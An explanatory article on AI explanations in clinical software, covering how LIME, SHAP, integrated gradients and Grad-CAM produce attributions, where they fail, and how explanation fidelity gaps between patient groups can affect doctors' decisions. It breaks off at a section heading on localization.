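# AI Explanations for Clinicians: Differences in Quality Between Patient Groups and Their Effect on Medical Decisions

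## What an AI explanation looks like to a clinician

Hospitals use machine-learning software to estimate how likely a patient is to have a disease, or how urgently someone should look at a scan. Many of these products also display something meant to show what the estimate is based on, such as a list of lab values, a colored patch on an X-ray, a few similar patients or a short text. Researchers call this an AI explanation. An explanation can misrepresent how the software reached its estimate even when the estimate is correct. It can also be wrong more often for one patient group than for another, where a patient group is any set of patients who share an attribute such as sex, race, ethnicity, age band or skin tone. Clinicians who use explanations to decide when to rely on the software's estimate might make worse decisions for the patients whose explanations are worse.

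### What the model puts out, and why its reasoning is hidden

The simplest output is a flag. Annalise Enterprise, a triage product that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared in April 2025, checks chest X-rays for five findings, including a collapsed lung and fluid around the lung. When it detects one, it prompts the hospital's imaging system to move the X-ray up the worklist. According to the FDA (2025) clearance documents, the device "is not intended to direct attention to specific portions of an image". The radiologist learns that the X-ray may show a collapsed lung, but not where it appears on the image or why the device flagged it.

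A diagnostic model usually gives a number. Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by Prenosis, estimates whether a patient with a suspected infection has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, or will develop it within 24 hours. Clinicians order it much like a blood test. The software takes up to 22 inputs from the patient's record (such as age, vital signs and blood results) and returns a score from 0 to 100 with one of four risk categories. Scores above 87.2 are in the very high category. Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore* (2024), a copy of the FDA's decision summary, includes a warning that the score is not a probability, so a score of 20 does not mean a 20% chance of sepsis.

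A clinician who sees a score of 92 cannot work out how the model produced it. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons why predictive models are hard to understand: complexity and proprietary design. Sepsis ImmunoScore is an example of complexity. It averages the results of 1,000 decision trees, each a flowchart of questions about the inputs, and then adjusts the average with another formula. A person could read any one of these trees but could not follow all of them at once. Annalise Enterprise uses a neural network trained on more than 750,000 chest X-ray studies, which stores what it has learned as a mass of numbers that have no clinical meaning individually. According to *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026), many of the most sophisticated medical models are inscrutable even to technical experts. When a model is proprietary, its owner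 may keep the details secret even if experts could understand them.

A black-box model is a prediction model whose workings its user cannot read directly. A post-hoc explanation is an account of the model's predictions, produced by a separate method after training. Because the method is separate, its explanation can differ from what the model actually does. Fidelity is how closely the explanation matches the model's actual behavior.

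### Four kinds of display

Models that work on lab values and vital signs usually display a ranked list of factors. Innolitics reproduces a sample ImmunoScore screen for a patient with a score of 92. The screen lists a respiratory rate of 63 breaths a minute, a systolic blood pressure of 77, a temperature of 39.92 °C and four blood results as increasing the risk of sepsis. It lists platelets, creatinine, the patient's age of 56 and a white cell count of 11.5 as decreasing the risk. A method called SHAP produces both lists by splitting the score into one contribution per input. Explanations that score each input in this way are called attributions.

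The white cell count of 11.5 appears among the reassuring factors, even though it is slightly above the normal range in many laboratories and doctors tend to read a raised count as a sign of infection. This may not be a mistake. The lists describe the model's arithmetic, and according to the documentation, the relationship between the inputs and the estimate may be complex. But the clinician cannot tell from the screen whether the entry reflects something the model learned from its training patients or a fault in the explanation.

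Heat maps do the same for images. Lunit INSIGHT MMG, which analyzes screening mammograms, marks suspicious areas with a color or grayscale map and gives each breast an abnormality score. According to the FDA (2026) clearance documents, physicians are to look at the map and score only after finishing their own first read. Lunit cautions in its product sheet that the score represents the AI's confidence, not the severity of the lesion.

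The colored patch a radiologist sees on a scan can be either a prediction or an attribution. Some products are built to find and mark regions, so the mark is itself the prediction. For example, Qure.ai's qXR-Detect highlights suspicious areas on chest X-rays and sorts them into six categories. The FDA (2026) documents for it report how well its marks matched reference annotations by three human readers, which tests whether the software is right about the patient. With an attribution, the model outputs only "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", and a separate method colors the pixels that seem to have driven that output. An attribution map can mark an area that really is diseased and still misrepresent how the model reached its output, because the model was using something else.

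Similar-case explanations show the clinician earlier patients, or typical examples, that resemble the current patient. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of imaging models. Attributions appeared in 37 of the studies and example-based explanations in 11. Some example-based methods identify the training images that most influenced a prediction, and some compare parts of the new image with prototypes that the model has learned. Others produce a counterfactual, a version of the patient's image altered just enough to change the prediction.

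A written rationale gives the reasons in sentences, for instance that pneumonia is likely because the patient has a fever and a dense area in the right lower lung. Simple versions consist of if-then rules. Epic's *Predictive DSI* (2025), a document from a leading vendor of hospital record systems, describes notification text, visual aids and cues that help users understand which factors a predictive model considers. Large language models can write much longer rationales in fluent medical prose. Fluent prose is not evidence that a rationale is faithful, because the text is another output of the model and may not match how the model reached its answer.

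### What explanations are for

Dai and colleagues give the usual rationale for AI explanations. Doctors need to understand clearly how a model behaves to judge when and how much to rely on it, and to detect its systematic errors and biases. They also have to account for their decisions to patients.

Appropriate reliance means following AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (2025) relays the argument that trust should be appropriate rather than maximal, and the FDA (2024) listed overreliance among the risks to health when it authorized Sepsis ImmunoScore. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026) showed 16 HIV clinicians in South Carolina a mock-up that displayed a patient's risk of treatment failure with an attribution beside it. One of them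 would open the explanation only when the prediction conflicted with their own sense of the patient. This saves time, but it doesn't help patients when the clinician and the model agree and are both wrong.

An explanation exposes an error when it lists a factor that should not affect the prediction. Models sometimes learn shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but are not evidence of the disease, such as the name of the hospital where the patient was treated. A clinician who sees the hospital's name at the top of the list knows to discount the prediction. This works only if the explanation is faithful, meaning it shows the factors the model actually used, and the clinician reads it critically.

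The second condition may be harder to meet. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed 14 intensive-care doctors and nurses in Australia about a tool that predicts when a patient will deteriorate and lists the three main factors behind each prediction. The researchers had computed the factors by two methods. For one patient, the top factor from one method matched the vital sign that had set off the alarm, while none of the three factors from the other method did. This did not greatly concern the clinicians as long as the alert was accurate. They seem to have judged the explanation by whether the alert was right, which is what an explanation is supposed to help them work out. However, the researchers had deliberately chosen cases in which the alert was correct, so the interviews don't show how the same clinicians would respond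 to a wrong one.

The HIV clinicians whom Wu and colleagues interviewed felt unable to justify acting on a prediction without some insight into how the system had calculated it. One also wanted to act on the factors themselves, for example by fixing a patient's lack of transport if it accounted for half of their risk. But an attribution gives a factor's contribution to the prediction, which does not prove that changing the factor would change what happens to the patient. For patients, *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* (2026) recommends an explanation in everyday words that covers how certain the result is and whether they now have different choices, and that clearly separates the algorithm's estimate from the clinician's recommendation.

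Not everyone accepts that clinicians need explanations. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) collects arguments on both sides, including the view that clinicians who are satisfied that a tool is accurate and reliable do not need an in-depth account of each output. This seems right for average performance, but even a reliable tool makes errors, and its overall accuracy does not indicate which patients those errors affect. An explanation should help clinicians recognize those cases, but experiments on whether it does have had mixed results.

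### The hypothetical hospital

Dai and colleagues illustrate the concern about patient groups with an invented example. Doctors diagnose disease with the help of a model that relies on irrelevant features, such as the hospital's name and the patient's zip code. Each prediction comes with a post-hoc explanation. The explanations for men are accurate and show the irrelevant features, so doctors distrust the model and rely on their own judgment. The explanations for women are less accurate and show fever and heart rate instead. Doctors find these reasons sensible, follow the model, and misdiagnose women more often than men.

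Suppose a hospital sees 100 men and 100 women, and half of each group is ill. In each group, the model misses 10 of the 50 ill patients and wrongly flags 10 of the 50 healthy ones, for a total of 20 errors. Doctors working alone would make 10 errors in each group. Solely because the explanations differ, the doctors set the model aside for the men and make 10 errors, but follow it for the women and make 20. An audit of the model's predictions would find no difference between the groups, because the model treats them identically.

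The example depends on assumptions that may fail in a real hospital. It assumes that doctors notice the explanation, recognize a zip code as a bad reason, and judge the model one screen at a time. A doctor who had seen zip codes on the screens of ten male patients might well stop trusting the model for everybody, which would protect the women too. The example also assumes that doctors' own judgment is better than the model's. If doctors working alone made 30 errors per hundred patients, the accurate explanations would hurt the men, who would end up with 30 errors against the women's 20. Dai and colleagues call the scenario stylized, and their experiments measured explanations without involving any doctors.

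### Four questions that sound alike

Discussions of fairness in medical AI often run together four questions that can have different answers for the same product:

1. Is the model equally accurate for each group?
2. Is the explanation equally faithful to the model for each group?
3. Does the explanation reveal whether the model uses race or sex?
4. Do clinicians use the explanation equally well for each group?

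Equal accuracy is the most familiar of these. *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores* (Watson, Updike and colleagues, 2026) compared how well the score separated patients with sepsis from those without it across subgroups by sex, age and race or ethnicity, using 6,027 patient encounters at seven US hospitals. This comparison needs only the scores, the diagnoses and enough patients in each group. Some test sets have too few patients from a group. The 2,412 mammograms on which Lunit tested its software, for example, included nine from American Indian or Alaska Native women.

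Two of the formal criteria for fair predictions recur throughout this subject. Demographic parity holds when the model flags the same share of patients in every group, regardless of what share of each group is ill. Equalized odds holds when the model flags the same share of ill patients in every group and the same share of healthy patients in every group. The invented hospital's model meets both criteria. It flags 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, and in each group it catches 40 of the 50 ill patients and wrongly flags 10 of the 50 healthy ones. Neither criterion covers explanations, so a model can satisfy both while its explanations mislead doctors about only one group.

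An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches the model, and a fidelity gap is a difference in that match between patient groups. Measuring the gap requires running the model many times on altered inputs, which a clinician at the bedside cannot do. It does not require knowing which patients were actually ill.

Dai and colleagues distinguish equal fidelity from whether an explanation accurately shows how fair the model is. An explanation method could omit race from the list of factors for every patient, even though the model uses it. This would hide the model's use of race without creating a fidelity gap, because the explanations would be equally unfaithful to all groups. A method could also report race correctly for everyone but be less accurate about the other factors for women. If a model never receives race as an input but uses zip code, which closely tracks race in many cities,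 a perfectly faithful explanation will list zip code, and the clinician has to recognize its link to race.

The doctors in the invented hospital respond sensibly to whatever each screen shows, for men and women alike. Real clinicians may treat patient groups differently, even when the explanations are equally faithful for each group. They might accept a weak reason more readily for an elderly patient than for a young one. Even a neutral habit could lead them to scrutinize explanations less for one group. If clinicians open the explanation only when they disagree with the model, as the participant in the HIV study would, and they disagree less often about one group, they will read fewer explanations for that group and have fewer chances to catch a bad one.

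## How attribution methods work and where they fail

An attribution divides a prediction among the model's inputs, and there is often more than one defensible way to do it. For example, a sepsis model might have only two inputs, high lactate (often a sign that tissues are short of oxygen) and low blood pressure. Suppose it predicts a sepsis risk of 0.1 for a patient with neither sign, 0.3 with high lactate alone, 0.2 with low blood pressure alone and 0.6 with both. Having both signs raises the risk by 0.5, but high lactate alone adds 0.2 and low blood pressure alone adds 0.1. The remaining 0.2 appears only when the signs occur together, and an attribution method needs a rule for dividing it between them.

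LIME and SHAP alter the inputs and measure how the prediction changes, so they can explain almost any model. Integrated gradients and Grad-CAM use a neural network's internal calculations, usually to make heat maps.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which explains one prediction by fitting a surrogate model. A surrogate is a simple model that imitates the black-box model, in this case only for inputs that resemble the patient's. LIME has four steps:

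1. Make many altered copies of the patient's record by switching off randomly chosen inputs.
2. Run the black-box model on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight, which shrinks as the copy becomes less like the real patient.
4. Fit a linear model with only a few inputs to the weighted results. Its coefficients are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimizes

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

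f is the black-box model. L measures how poorly g approximates f by taking the squared difference between their predictions for each copy, multiplying it by the copy's weight πₓ, and summing over all the copies. Ω penalizes complexity, which keeps the list short enough to read. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the patient and σ, the kernel width, controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.

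The two-input model allows only four different copies. Suppose the unaltered patient gets a weight of 1, a copy with one sign removed gets 1/2 and a copy with neither sign gets 1/4. The best-fitting linear model then gives lactate a score of 0.33 and blood pressure 0.23. If the weights fall more steeply, to 1/10 and 1/100, the scores become 0.38 and 0.28, even though the patient and the two-input model are the same.

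*Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) notes that LIME's fidelity is sensitive to the kernel width, the number of copies and the strength of the complexity penalty. Ribeiro and colleagues called LIME fairly robust to noise from the random sampling in its first step, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) counts this sampling among the sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. With too few copies, two runs on the same patient can produce different lists.

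Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME's fidelity on classifiers of product reviews that were simple enough to know which words they used. Each classifier used at most ten words per review, and LIME recovered more than 90% of them on average. This is a good result, but a model that simple hardly needs a post-hoc explanation. If a model is highly non-linear even among cases similar to the patient's, there may be no linear surrogate that imitates it well. LIME can detect this by calculating how well the surrogate fits. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested showing users that figure, which would help a clinician see when not to rely on the explanation.

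### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. To score an input, the method adds the inputs to the model one at a time, in every possible order. It records how much the prediction changes when that input joins, and averages the changes. The two-input model has two orders:

| Order | Lactate adds | Low blood pressure adds |
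|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 |
| Blood pressure first | 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Lactate receives 0.3 and blood pressure 0.2, which sum to the rise of 0.5. In effect, the method has split the joint 0.2 equally. For a model with a set F of inputs, the score of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

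The sum runs over every set S of inputs that excludes i. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i, and the second is the change in the prediction when i is added to S.

SHAP applies this idea to prediction models. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) showed that among explanations that add up one score per input, only Shapley values meet three conditions. First, the scores plus a starting value must equal the prediction. Second, an absent input must score zero. Third, if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score must not fall. LIME can break the first and third conditions because its weights are chosen by judgment. In the first LIME fit above, the starting value and the two scores add up to 0.58, but the model's prediction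 is 0.6.

The proof shows how to divide a prediction among the inputs only after someone has decided what the model predicts without a given input. Most models cannot run with arbitrary inputs missing, so SHAP fills in values from other patients and averages the resulting predictions. By Lundberg and Lee's definition, those values should come from patients who match the known inputs. This is difficult to compute, so a common shortcut treats the inputs as independent and takes values from any patient. The shortcut can create impossible patients, such as a pregnant 80-year-old, and the explanation then depends partly on the model's predictions for them.

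The two ways of filling the gap can give different scores. Suppose a model receives both race and zip code but uses only zip code. The shortcut gives race a score of zero because the model doesn't use it, while the original definition gives race some of the credit because knowing a patient's race helps predict their zip code. A clinician who sees "SHAP" on a screen can't tell which version produced the list.

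The amount of computation is another limitation. For a model with 22 inputs, the most that Sepsis ImmunoScore takes, an exact calculation covers more than four million combinations of inputs. Kernel SHAP instead runs the model on a sample of them and fits a weighted linear model, as LIME does, but with weights derived from Shapley theory. Like LIME's, its results can vary from run to run if the sample is small.

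### The choice of reference patients

The patients who supply the missing values are the reference population, and choosing a different population changes the explanation. For example, Lundberg and Lee show that in a linear model with independent inputs, an input's score is its weight times the difference between the patient's value and the reference population's mean for that input.

Suppose a model gives creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, a weight of 0.2, and a patient has a creatinine of 1.3. The mean among all patients is 1.0, so creatinine contributes 0.2 × (1.3 − 1.0) = 0.06 to the model's output. The mean in the patient's own group is 1.2, and using that as the reference instead reduces the contribution to 0.2 × (1.3 − 1.2) = 0.02.

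Both figures are correct. The first helps explain why this patient's estimate differs from the average for all patients, and the second why it differs from the average for the patient's group. The 0.04 difference between the figures is included in the starting value, which is higher for the group because its mean creatinine is higher. A screen that lists only the factors would not show this. The choice of reference can also reverse a factor's direction. A creatinine of 1.1 raises the estimate by 0.02 relative to all patients but lowers it by 0.02 relative to the group, so it could appear in either the "increasing risk" or the "decreasing risk" list.

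This might explain the odd entry on the Sepsis ImmunoScore screen, where a white cell count of 11.5 appeared among the reassuring factors. Clinicians order the score for patients with suspected infections, whose average count may well be higher than 11.5. Compared with that average, 11.5 would be low, even though it is slightly high for a healthy person. Anyone comparing explanations between patient groups also has to check that both used the same reference, or they may mistake a difference in reference for a difference in quality.

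### Integrated gradients

A gradient measures how much a model's output would change if an input changed slightly. It is a natural way to score pixels, but it fails where the output levels off. If a model's risk estimate rises with lactate up to a value of 4 and then stays flat, a slight change in lactate makes no difference for a patient with a value of 8. Lactate then scores zero for that patient, even though it raised the estimate.

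Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, addressed this with integrated gradients. The method starts from a baseline input, such as an all-black image, changes it gradually into the real one and adds up the gradients along the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here x is the real input, x′ is the baseline, F is the model, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. In practice, 20 to 300 steps are enough to approximate the integral. The scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the real input and the baseline.

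If the sepsis model varies smoothly between its four cases, with risk equal to 0.1 + 0.2 × lactate + 0.1 × pressure + 0.2 × lactate × pressure, integrated gradients gives the same result as the Shapley calculation, 0.3 for lactate and 0.2 for pressure. But the two methods can disagree, as Sundararajan and colleagues show with a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs. When the inputs are 1 and 3 and both baselines are zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while the Shapley calculation splits it equally. They concede that preferring either answer seems "somewhat subjective".

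Integrated gradients depends on its baseline as much as SHAP depends on its reference population. The formula multiplies by each pixel's difference from the baseline, so a black pixel always scores zero when the baseline is black. Air looks dark on a chest X-ray, and a collapsed lung leaves a pocket of air around it. The pixels that show the disease could therefore receive almost no credit, however much the model relies on them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of the mathematics behind these methods, finds that several sets of axioms lead to integrated gradients, but each proof assumes a class of methods and a path from the baseline in advance.

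### Grad-CAM

Many image models are convolutional networks, which pass an image through layers of filters. Each filter produces a feature map, a coarse grid that records where in the image its pattern occurs. Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, combines the feature maps of the last convolutional layer into one heat map. It calculates how strongly each feature map affects the score for a class, such as "pneumonia", by averaging the gradients over the whole grid. It then adds up the maps with these averages as weights and sets every negative value to zero:

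heat map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ)

Aᵏ is the k-th feature map, αₖ is its weight, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The display software stretches the result over the original image.

The grid is only 14 by 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, so a small nodule may occupy less than one cell. The smooth outline that a radiologist sees comes from stretching the grid to the size of the image. The heat map also leaves out anything that counted against the diagnosis, because the method discards negative values. Each feature map has a single weight for the whole grid, so a region can light up where a filter responds strongly, even if that region had little effect on the score.

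Selvaraju and colleagues made the heat map much sharper by multiplying it by the output of another method, Guided Backpropagation, which traces the score back to individual pixels and drops negative signals on the way. The combination is called Guided Grad-CAM.

### Heat maps that barely depend on the model

A sharper heat map does not necessarily describe the network more faithfully. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys everything the network has learned, so a heat map that describes the network should change completely. The heat maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed almost the same.

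With integrated gradients, the original pattern of positive and negative scores disappeared almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the outline of the bird in the test photo remained visible. The outline remained because integrated gradients multiplies gradients by the image.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, so the networks did no better than guessing on new images. The Guided Backpropagation maps still highlighted most of the handwritten digit. An edge detector, which uses no trained model, produced images much like some of the heat maps. A map that traces the ribs and the border of the heart would look anatomically sensible to a radiologist whether or not the model had learned anything medically relevant.

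*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later argued that whether a method passes a sanity check depends on the task. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed when the images contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) found that Guided Backpropagation also passed a weight-randomization test on chest X-rays. Tests on everyday photos therefore seem a poor basis for approving or rejecting a method for medical use. Researchers still run the weight-randomization test on each new setup. For example, *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) applied it to 200 chest X-rays, using a convolutional network and a vision transformer, a newer type of network that processes an image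 as a set of patches.

### Localization in chest X-rays

Localization is how well a heat map overlaps the region that experts marked as diseased. Arun and colleagues measured it for eight attribution methods on two public sets of chest X-rays. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a map covers more of the diseased pixels and fewer of the others. They compared the maps with the output of networks trained specifically to locate disease, and with a single map made by averaging the experts' markings from other patients.

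| | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to locate disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| Best heat map method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Same average map for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Worst heat map method (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |

The average map contains no information about the individual patient, yet for pneumonia it scored higher than every method except XRAI. XRAI failed the weight-randomization test on both sets of X-rays. The researchers also trained the same network twice and compared the two sets of heat maps, using an index on which identical images score 1. For collapsed lungs, the methods scored between 0.176 and 0.643, compared with 0.976 for the network trained to outline the disease. All eight methods failed at least one test.

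*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui et al., 2021) compared seven methods with radiologists. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of findings as the reference, and a separate group outlined them again to show how well humans agree. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but its overlap with the reference was about a quarter worse than the second group's. The gap was largest for lung lesions, at 76%, and was generally larger for findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places. Grad-CAM did better than the radiologists on two findings, including consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung.

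The model was excellent at detecting support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with a score of 0.969 out of 1 for separating X-rays with devices from those without. But the hottest point of the heat map fell on the device only 36% of the time. A radiologist could easily take a map that missed the device as a sign that the model was wrong.

Poor localization does not prove that a heat map is unfaithful. Suppose a model detects collapsed lungs by the chest tube that doctors insert to treat them. A faithful map would highlight the tube and score worse on localization than an unfaithful map that highlighted the lung. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they could not easily tell whether the model or the heat map method was at fault. Sundararajan and colleagues had the same difficulty with every empirical test they considered, so they turned to axioms.

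### Disagreement between methods

The weaknesses of individual methods might matter less if several methods gave the same answer. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. The interviewees cared mostly about which factors ranked highest, their order, and the direction of their effects. The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients, on criminal justice, credit, news and photo data.

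The amount of disagreement varied widely. On news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. On photos divided into segments, LIME and Kernel SHAP shared 95% of their top segments. But the pixel-by-pixel correlation between two gradient methods, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, was only 0.001. Methods tended to disagree more with more inputs and more complex models, which is a concern for medicine, although none of the datasets were medical.

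Two attribution methods can disagree without either being wrong, and when one is wrong, the disagreement does not show which. Plain gradients measure how sensitive the model's output is to a slight change in an input, while integrated gradients measures how much the input contributes relative to a baseline, so they can rank the same inputs differently and both be correct. Users seldom have a principled way to choose between methods. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations, 86% of responses either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favorite method, or amounted to not knowing what to do. A clinician normally sees only one explanation and has no sign that another method would have given a different one.

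A single method can also be inconsistent. Explanations are stable if nearly identical inputs receive nearly identical explanations. Dai and colleagues point out that explanations can be unstable even when the model is stable. If two almost identical patients get almost identical risk estimates but very different lists of reasons, it is hard to believe that both lists are right.

### What newer tests add

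Recent work tests more directly whether the highlighted region affects the prediction. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) examined heat maps from medical vision-language models, which take an image and text and answer in words. The first test compared each map's overlap with the diseased area to its overlap with decoy boxes that were shifted, far away or the wrong size. The second compared the maps with radiologists' outlines. The third covered the X-ray's 256 patches one at a time to see whether the highlighted patches were the ones that changed the output.

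Every vision-language model failed at least one of the three tests, while ordinary classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed all three. Evidence about heat maps from older classifiers therefore doesn't apply to the newer models. The classifiers did better than the earlier studies might suggest, but beating decoy boxes is easier than matching a radiologist's outline.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) discusses a problem with covering up parts of an image, using breast MRI as a case study. A patch painted in one fixed color can look unlike anything in the training data, so the prediction may drop because the image is strange rather than because the patch hid something important. For vision transformers, it is better to make the network skip the patch, but this is not yet common in medical imaging. Some published fidelity scores for medical heat maps may therefore partly reflect the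 masking.

Larger models do not seem to solve the problem either. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) found no consistent improvement in tests that included X-rays of collapsed lungs. A hospital that upgrades to a larger model can't assume that the heat maps will improve.

### Why a location is not a reason

Even a perfectly faithful heat map shows only a location. When Selvaraju and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to a photo that their network labeled "tiger cat", the map highlighted the cat but did not show why the network chose that label over another kind of cat. On a chest X-ray, a bright patch over the lower right lung could mean that the model detected pneumonia, an old scar, a piece of tubing or a difference in exposure. A radiologist who sees pneumonia there will naturally assume that the model detected it too.

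A heat map can expose a shortcut that lies in a different part of the image from the disease. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, 10 of them trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible factor. After they saw explanations that highlighted the snow, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. If the shortcut had been on the animal itself, such as a collar that only the huskies wore, a coarse heat map would have highlighted the dog and looked reasonable.

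Some shortcuts are not confined to one part of an image. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photos "retro". No selection of image regions can explain that label, because the tone covers the whole photo. The medical equivalent would be a model that recognizes a hospital by the overall brightness or contrast of its scanner's images. A heat map would still highlight some regions, and if those happened to be the lungs, the clinician would have no reason to suspect the scanner.

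## Measuring explanation quality for each patient group

To compare explanations between patient groups, researchers score each patient's explanation, average the scores within each group and look at the difference. They use several scores, which measure different things:

| Measure | What it checks | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Whether a surrogate's predictions match the model's | Both sets of predictions |
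| Prediction gap | Whether the prediction depends on inputs that the explanation left out | Many runs of the model |
| Stability | Whether nearly identical patients get similar explanations | Explanations of altered records |
| Consistency | Whether the same patient gets the same explanation twice | Repeated explanations of one record |
| Sparsity | How many inputs get more than a negligible score | The explanation alone |
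| Localization | Whether a heat map overlaps the diseased region | Expert annotations |

Only localization needs experts to annotate images. A hospital that can run the model could compute the other measures from ordinary patient records.

### Agreement with the model

The simplest measure of fidelity applies to surrogate models, which make predictions of their own. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, define it for N patients as

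Fidelity = (1/N) Σ L(B(xᵢ), E(xᵢ))

B is the black-box model, E is the surrogate and L is a measure of performance. If L is accuracy, fidelity is the share of patients whom the surrogate and the model place on the same side of a cutoff, such as a 50% risk. A surrogate with perfect fidelity copies all the model's mistakes. The cutoff hides some of the surrogate's errors, because its estimate of 51% counts as a match when the model's estimate is 99%.

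This measure doesn't work well for SHAP. SHAP scores plus their starting value always add up to the model's prediction, so the agreement is perfect for every patient, whether or not the individual scores make sense. Balagopalan and colleagues therefore found no SHAP fidelity gap until they restricted the explanations to a subset of the inputs. Dai and colleagues, who measured fidelity differently, found gaps more often with SHAP than with any other method.

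### Prediction gap

Dai and colleagues tested whether an explanation's top inputs are the ones that matter. They kept the five highest-scoring inputs fixed, added a little random noise to all the others, and recorded how much the predicted risk changed. They repeated this 1,000 times per patient and averaged the changes:

Prediction gap = (1/m) Σⱼ |h(x) − h(x̃ⱼ)|

Here h(x) is the patient's predicted risk, x̃ⱼ is the j-th noisy copy of the record and m is the number of copies. A smaller gap means higher fidelity. If noise in the unlisted inputs changes a predicted sepsis risk of 0.60 by only 0.01 on average, the list has probably captured the main factors, but an average change of 0.15 means the list has missed something that affects the prediction.

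Other tests delete the top inputs and measure how far the prediction falls, or keep only the top inputs and delete the rest. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that such definitions of faithfulness are not equivalent. Suppose a model uses the higher of two nearly identical temperature readings. Deleting either one barely changes the prediction, so a test that deletes one input at a time would make temperature look unimportant. The choice of what replaces a deleted value also has a significant effect on the score, according to *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022).

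A difference in the prediction gap between groups may come from the model. When a model predicts a risk close to 0 or 1, small amounts of noise may barely change its prediction. If it makes such predictions for more men than women, men will tend to have smaller prediction gaps even if the listed inputs are random. Repeating the test with five randomly chosen inputs would show how much of the difference comes from the model.

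For models with one fixed weight per input, such as logistic regression, Dai and colleagues compared the explanation with the model directly. They calculated the share of the explanation's top five inputs that were also among the five with the largest weights. This measure can mark a correct SHAP explanation as wrong, because SHAP scores depend on the patient's values and the weights don't. If creatinine has a large weight but the patient's creatinine is average, its correct SHAP score is near zero, and its absence from the top five counts as an error.

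### Stability, consistency and sparsity

To measure stability, Dai and colleagues added noise to all the inputs, explained each noisy copy and compared the results with the original explanation:

Instability = (1/m) Σⱼ ‖E(x) − E(x̃ⱼ)‖₁

In this formula, E(x) is the list of scores, and the double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences between two lists. If lactate and blood pressure score 0.30 and 0.20 for the patient's record but 0.25 and 0.28 for a noisy copy of it, the difference is 0.05 + 0.08 = 0.13. Inconsistency uses the same sum but compares runs on the same record with different random seeds, so it is zero for methods that involve no randomness.

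Neither measure compares the explanation with the model, so a method that gave every patient the same list would be rated perfectly stable and consistent. The sums also grow with the size of the scores, so a group with higher predicted risks may seem to have less stable explanations even if the order of the factors never changes.

Sparsity is the number of inputs that score above a threshold, which Dai and colleagues set at 0.01. As written, their formula doesn't count inputs that lower the risk, such as platelets and creatinine on the Sepsis ImmunoScore screen, because their scores are negative. To include them, the user must first remove the minus signs. A shorter list is easier to read, but it isn't necessarily more faithful to the model.

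### Localization

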